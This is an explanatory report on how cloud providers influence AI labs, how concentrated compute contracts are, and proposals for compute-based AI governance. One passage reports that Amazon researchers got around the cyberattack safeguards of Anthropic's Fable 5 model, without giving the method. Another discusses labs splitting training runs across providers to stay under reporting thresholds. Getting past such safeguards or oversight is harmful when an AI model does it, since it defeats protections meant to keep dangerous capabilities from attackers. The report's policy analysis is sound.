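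UK merger law distinguishes "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy, from "de facto control", the ability to determine it. Microsoft acknowledged having had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. In March 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that this influence was high but fell short of control. It found that Microsoft could use compute to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI, but that contract changes announced six weeks earlier had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft. The regulator might have found control if it had ruled before those changes.

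That conclusion concerned commercial policy. On research, the CMA found that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what to study. OpenAI also told the CMA that it alone divided its resources between research, safety work and products. This deserves some caution, because OpenAI initially denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but by September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs" and giving examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. By then OpenAI was discussing its restructuring, which gave it a reason to stress Microsoft's power.

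The strongest evidence that cloud companies can influence more than a lab's business came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. The board was responsible for ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, so its power to remove the chief executive mattered for safety as well as business. Microsoft had no part in the dismissal and less than an hour's notice of it. It then hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom had threatened to leave. The board reversed its decision within days.

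The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that Microsoft had not driven events. OpenAI's executives and staff were also important, and Microsoft's role in choosing the new board was not decisive. Microsoft had influence without a board seat because it had the servers and the rights to OpenAI's technology that the staff would need to continue their work elsewhere. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that month, "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything", in an interview that the FTC staff quoted.

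A few contract terms also affected technical decisions. When Microsoft let OpenAI build extra capacity with other suppliers in January 2025, OpenAI had to use some of it primarily for training. This requirement limited how OpenAI could divide its compute, although it favoured model development over serving customers, and it probably protected Microsoft's API business.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was "now able to release open weight models", which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. The wording implies that the earlier contract had restricted such releases. Such a restriction can matter for safety because a lab can't recall a model once people have copied it. Microsoft also had a commercial motive, since free copies would compete with the models it sold.

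The same agreement added a requirement that an independent panel verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Both companies had a financial stake in this technical judgement because Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was due to end when OpenAI reached AGI. In April 2026 they removed the link between AGI and the revenue share, and OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 regardless of technical progress.

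A special class of share lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company, as Mowshowitz explained from its IPO filing. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust that is meant to take over once enough founders leave. This makes it hard for Amazon to impose a research decision through its shareholding. Amazon can still give advice, and it has a right to be consulted on certain issues, some of which the CMA redacted.

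Neither regulator described a case in which a cloud provider chose a lab's research projects or made it drop a safety test. But both were studying competition, and both published their findings with many redactions, so such a case could have escaped notice. Investors could also affect safety without giving instructions. A lab that has promised to spend $250 billion on servers must earn or raise that money, which gives it a reason to release products sooner. The lab would still decide this itself, and it would face much the same pressure if it owed the money to a provider that held no shares.

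## Is compute concentrated in a few cloud companies, and what follows for regulation?

In July 2025 McLaughlin reported in The Information that AWS badly wanted the AI business of The Browser Company, a startup developing a web browser called Dia. AWS already ran the rest of Dia, but the company still needed a cloud provider for its AI features. The startup expected to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on the AI work, which could have made it one of Bedrock's top customers, according to a person involved in the discussion.

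The Browser Company tested AWS and Google Cloud and chose Google, despite generous financial incentives from AWS, according to a summary in TipRanks' *Here’s Why Some AI Startups Are Switching to Google Cloud from AWS*. Dia's AI features ran faster and cost less on Google Cloud because of Google's own Gemini model. A day after McLaughlin's story, he and Holmes similarly attributed Google's wider gains among AI developers to its ability to serve some models at a much lower price, in an article for The Information.

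Google was also winning business from AI labs. OpenAI had started to use Google Cloud, though it still relied mainly on Azure. Meta, which develops its own models, signed a six-year contract with Google worth more than $10 billion, according to The Information's report, as summarised by The Decoder. In autumn 2025 Anthropic secured access to up to one million of Google's AI chips, according to EMARKETER's *Google, Anthropic partner as AWS faces reliability doubts*.

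The Browser Company's choice is evidence of competition, because Google won on speed and price against a rival that was offering incentives. But a customer that moves from Amazon to Google leaves the market about as concentrated as before. Two other startups, Haize Labs and Leash Bio, left Google for AWS, partly to get better access to Nvidia chips, according to TipRanks. AWS still had more than twice Google Cloud's revenue.

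In another story for The Information, McLaughlin and Holmes reported that AWS and Google were making it easier for joint customers to move data and run applications across both clouds. AWS executives had insisted for years that customers could get everything they needed from AWS. Making it easier to use both clouds does not increase the number of large providers.

### The contracts of 2026

Labs have found some suppliers outside the three biggest clouds. OpenAI has a huge contract with Oracle, and Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX and from CoreWeave, which specializes in AI servers. The largest known contracts are still with four companies, three of which have also invested in the labs or agreed to do so.

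| Lab and provider | Lab's spending commitment | Provider's investment in the lab |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | Stake of about 27% |
| OpenAI and Oracle | $300 billion over five years | None known |
| OpenAI and Amazon | $38 billion, then another $100 billion over eight years | Up to $50 billion |
| Anthropic and Google | About $200 billion over five years, as reported | Up to $40 billion |
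| Anthropic and Amazon | More than $100 billion over ten years | $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more planned |

The Oracle figure and the larger Amazon figures for OpenAI come from The Next Web's *OpenAI's models are now available everywhere*. OpenAI's first AWS contract, for $38 billion, dates from autumn 2025, according to Artificial Intelligencer's *How Google regained its AI edge*.

Muppidi, Woo and Efrati reported the $200 billion figure in The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the deal. Mishra (2026) wrote in *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* that Reuters could not immediately verify the figure and that Anthropic declined to comment.

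If the figure is right, Google depends heavily on one customer. Its backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, was a little over $460 billion after the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Anthropic's $200 billion contract would make up 43% of that backlog if Google had already counted all of it. But the companies announced the contract in April, after the quarter ended. If Google had counted none of it, the contract would make up 30% of an enlarged backlog of $660 billion.

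According to the same story by The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about half of the nearly $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, so demand is even more concentrated than supply. (Mishra's summary gives "more than half", while DIGITIMES's *Anthropic strikes massive cloud pact with Google, highlighting AI industry concentration* gives "roughly half".) The two labs based their spending plans on revenue growing 20- to 30-fold by 2029. After Oracle announced its OpenAI contract, its shares fell 45% between September 2025 and May 2026.

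This matters for regulation as well as for investors, because a government that told Google to cut off Anthropic's servers would be asking it to risk a large part of that backlog.

### How cloud companies could help to regulate AI

Compute governance means overseeing AI development by monitoring or controlling access to computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, several of them OpenAI employees, makes the most detailed general case for it. The paper starts by arguing that the other inputs to AI are hard to control, because anyone with a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can pass it on. Chips are physical objects, so a seller or a data centre can keep people from using them.

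Large-scale AI work is also hard to hide because it often takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can measure compute fairly easily, and only a few companies design and make the most advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties would help governments see who is building powerful AI, steer resources towards beneficial uses, and enforce rules against dangerous ones.

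Cloud providers are a convenient place to regulate AI, since each one serves many developers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) compare them with banks, which must check their customers' identities and watch for money laundering. Under their proposal, providers would protect models from theft, verify customers' identities, record each customer's compute use, and restrict customers who break the rules.

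Providers already have much of the information they would need, because they bill customers for it. A provider can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use, and the time in seconds. One example in the paper is 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so the sum is

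60,000 × 10^15 × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

That is above 10^26, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a training run. Few customers of any provider can rent that many chips, so a rule with a threshold this high would apply to almost no one else.

A lab could try to stay under the threshold by starting a model's training with one provider and finishing it with another. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers also track how fast a customer uses compute. If a customer has enough chips to pass the threshold within a few months, the provider can flag the account even if the customer stops early. Providers might also have to share some information with each other.

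Providers can probably tell training from inference using technical data such as how heavily the chips work and how much they communicate with each other. They can't currently tell what data a lab trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without looking at its code and data. Some chips have secure areas that might one day let a lab prove such facts without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully tested this for AI training when Heim and colleagues wrote.

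Enforcement is technically the easiest part, since providers can already ration compute or cut customers off. McLaughlin reported that Microsoft rationed hardware among its own teams and that AWS limited customers' use of Claude, each company for its own reasons. No law sets out when a provider must restrict a customer's compute for the government, or how the customer can appeal.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms will let developers do more with fewer chips, and that some small, specialised models could be dangerous despite using little compute. Controls could expose private information or concentrate power in whoever runs them. A rule that covered only rented servers would miss labs that build their own data centres, so Heim and colleagues want regulation to cover companies' internal use of compute too.

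### What US rules require

The United States has not put most of this into practice. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained very large models (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024).

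The department stopped taking comments that April and does not appear to have issued a final rule. The best available evidence is weak. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 blog post by VOVE ID, which sells identity checks, described the final rule as still to come. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on large training runs. The identity checks are based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still require them.

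Congress has been working to close a related gap. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but the Commerce Department does not treat renting out the same chips over the internet as an export. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control such rentals, according to CM Trade Law (2026). The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, supports closing the gap but says that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

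Both measures target foreign customers, so neither would make Amazon check on Anthropic, or Microsoft on OpenAI. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American developers of frontier models, and it is mainly this extension that would make cloud companies police labs they partly own.

### Can a shareholder police a lab?

A regulator would have only a few large providers to train, inspect and talk to. But most of those providers have invested in the labs they would police. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a provider and a lab with close ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both make money from rapid progress. They suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, possibly licences for providers, and limits on the closest partnerships. The FTC's findings on these partnerships give some reason to take the worry seriously, although they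 concern competition, not false reports to a regulator.

In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had released on 9 June with protections against its use in cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about this on 11 June, which was close to the opposite of colluding with Anthropic. The next day the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Leo Schwartz, Stephanie Palazzolo, Catherine Perloff and Cory Weinberg first reported Jassy's calls in The Information.

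*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives a fuller and less dramatic account than the headlines suggesting Jassy had got the models banned. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the flaw when Jassy mentioned it on a White House call scheduled for another subject. Officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs. Much of this comes from people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted to make the company look better.

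At least four companies besides Amazon raised concerns before the order, according to an Axios report cited by GeekWire. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before the release of Fable 5, and officials were already unhappy about how widely Anthropic had shared Mythos. It is unclear whether Jassy expected the government to act as it did. Fortune (2026) reported that it was also unclear in the first days whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

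The flaw may have been minor. Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models, and Andrew Morris, an outside security expert, also thought the information was far from dangerous.

Amazon reported a problem with Anthropic's model despite having invested $13 billion in the company. This counts against the simplest version of the collusion worry, but it is only one case. It also has little to do with compute, because Amazon found the problem by using a finished model rather than by monitoring a customer's servers, and the government sent its order to Anthropic, not AWS.

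There is no evidence that Amazon's competing Nova models influenced Jassy, but a regulator that relied on reports from cloud companies would have to account for such rivalry. A provider could exaggerate a lab's violations to help its own products, or hide them to protect its investment in the lab, so the regulator would need its own way to check the reports.

The dispute's outcome gave cloud companies a bigger role in judging safety. Anthropic said it was drafting a common scale for flaws of this kind with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much a flaw adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and to use. These companies have the expertise to write such a scale. But its scores could affect when governments intervene against a model, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google both sell Claude and make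 competing models.

### Would more suppliers make oversight easier or harder?

More suppliers would make each lab less dependent on any one of them. A lab could turn down unwelcome terms, and a regulator could order one provider to stop serving a lab without automatically shutting down all of the lab's products. Customers would benefit too, as The Browser Company did when it had a second bid. A lab with several suppliers is also less exposed to failures like the AWS outage in October 2025, which disrupted a large part of the web.

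New suppliers could also be more independent. Oracle has no known stake in OpenAI, so it has less reason than Microsoft to protect the value of the lab's shares. It would still be reluctant to report OpenAI for a violation, because it needs OpenAI to pay for a $300 billion contract. Banning cloud companies from owning shares in labs would therefore remove only part of the conflict of interest.

The case against more suppliers is that a regulator would have more companies to watch, and labs could split their work among more providers. Some providers might try to win customers by checking less carefully. Heim and colleagues raise a similar problem, that strict rules in one country could push customers to another. Large providers can also spread the cost of good security over many customers, which matters if thieves are trying to steal a model.

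These problems seem manageable for training runs. Few companies can host a frontier run, and even if their number doubled, there would still be far fewer of them than banks. The problems are harder to manage for inference, because a lab can spread it over many small sites. A regulator that cares mostly about training should probably worry more about how much each provider could lose by reporting its biggest customer than about the number of providers.

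### Has McLaughlin's reporting influenced policy?

None of the main policy papers on compute governance, and no official report, is known to cite McLaughlin's stories, so their influence on policy has not been shown. FTC staff have cited The Information, which suggests that regulators use the outlet, but this is not evidence that they use his stories in particular.

The timing also makes it unlikely that McLaughlin's reporting greatly influenced the two main papers. Both came out in early 2024, before his stories on the limits on Claude and on Google's gains. Their central arguments are based on the physical properties of chips and on comparisons with other regulated industries, so they don't depend on reporting about server shortages. Officials may have read his work without citing it.
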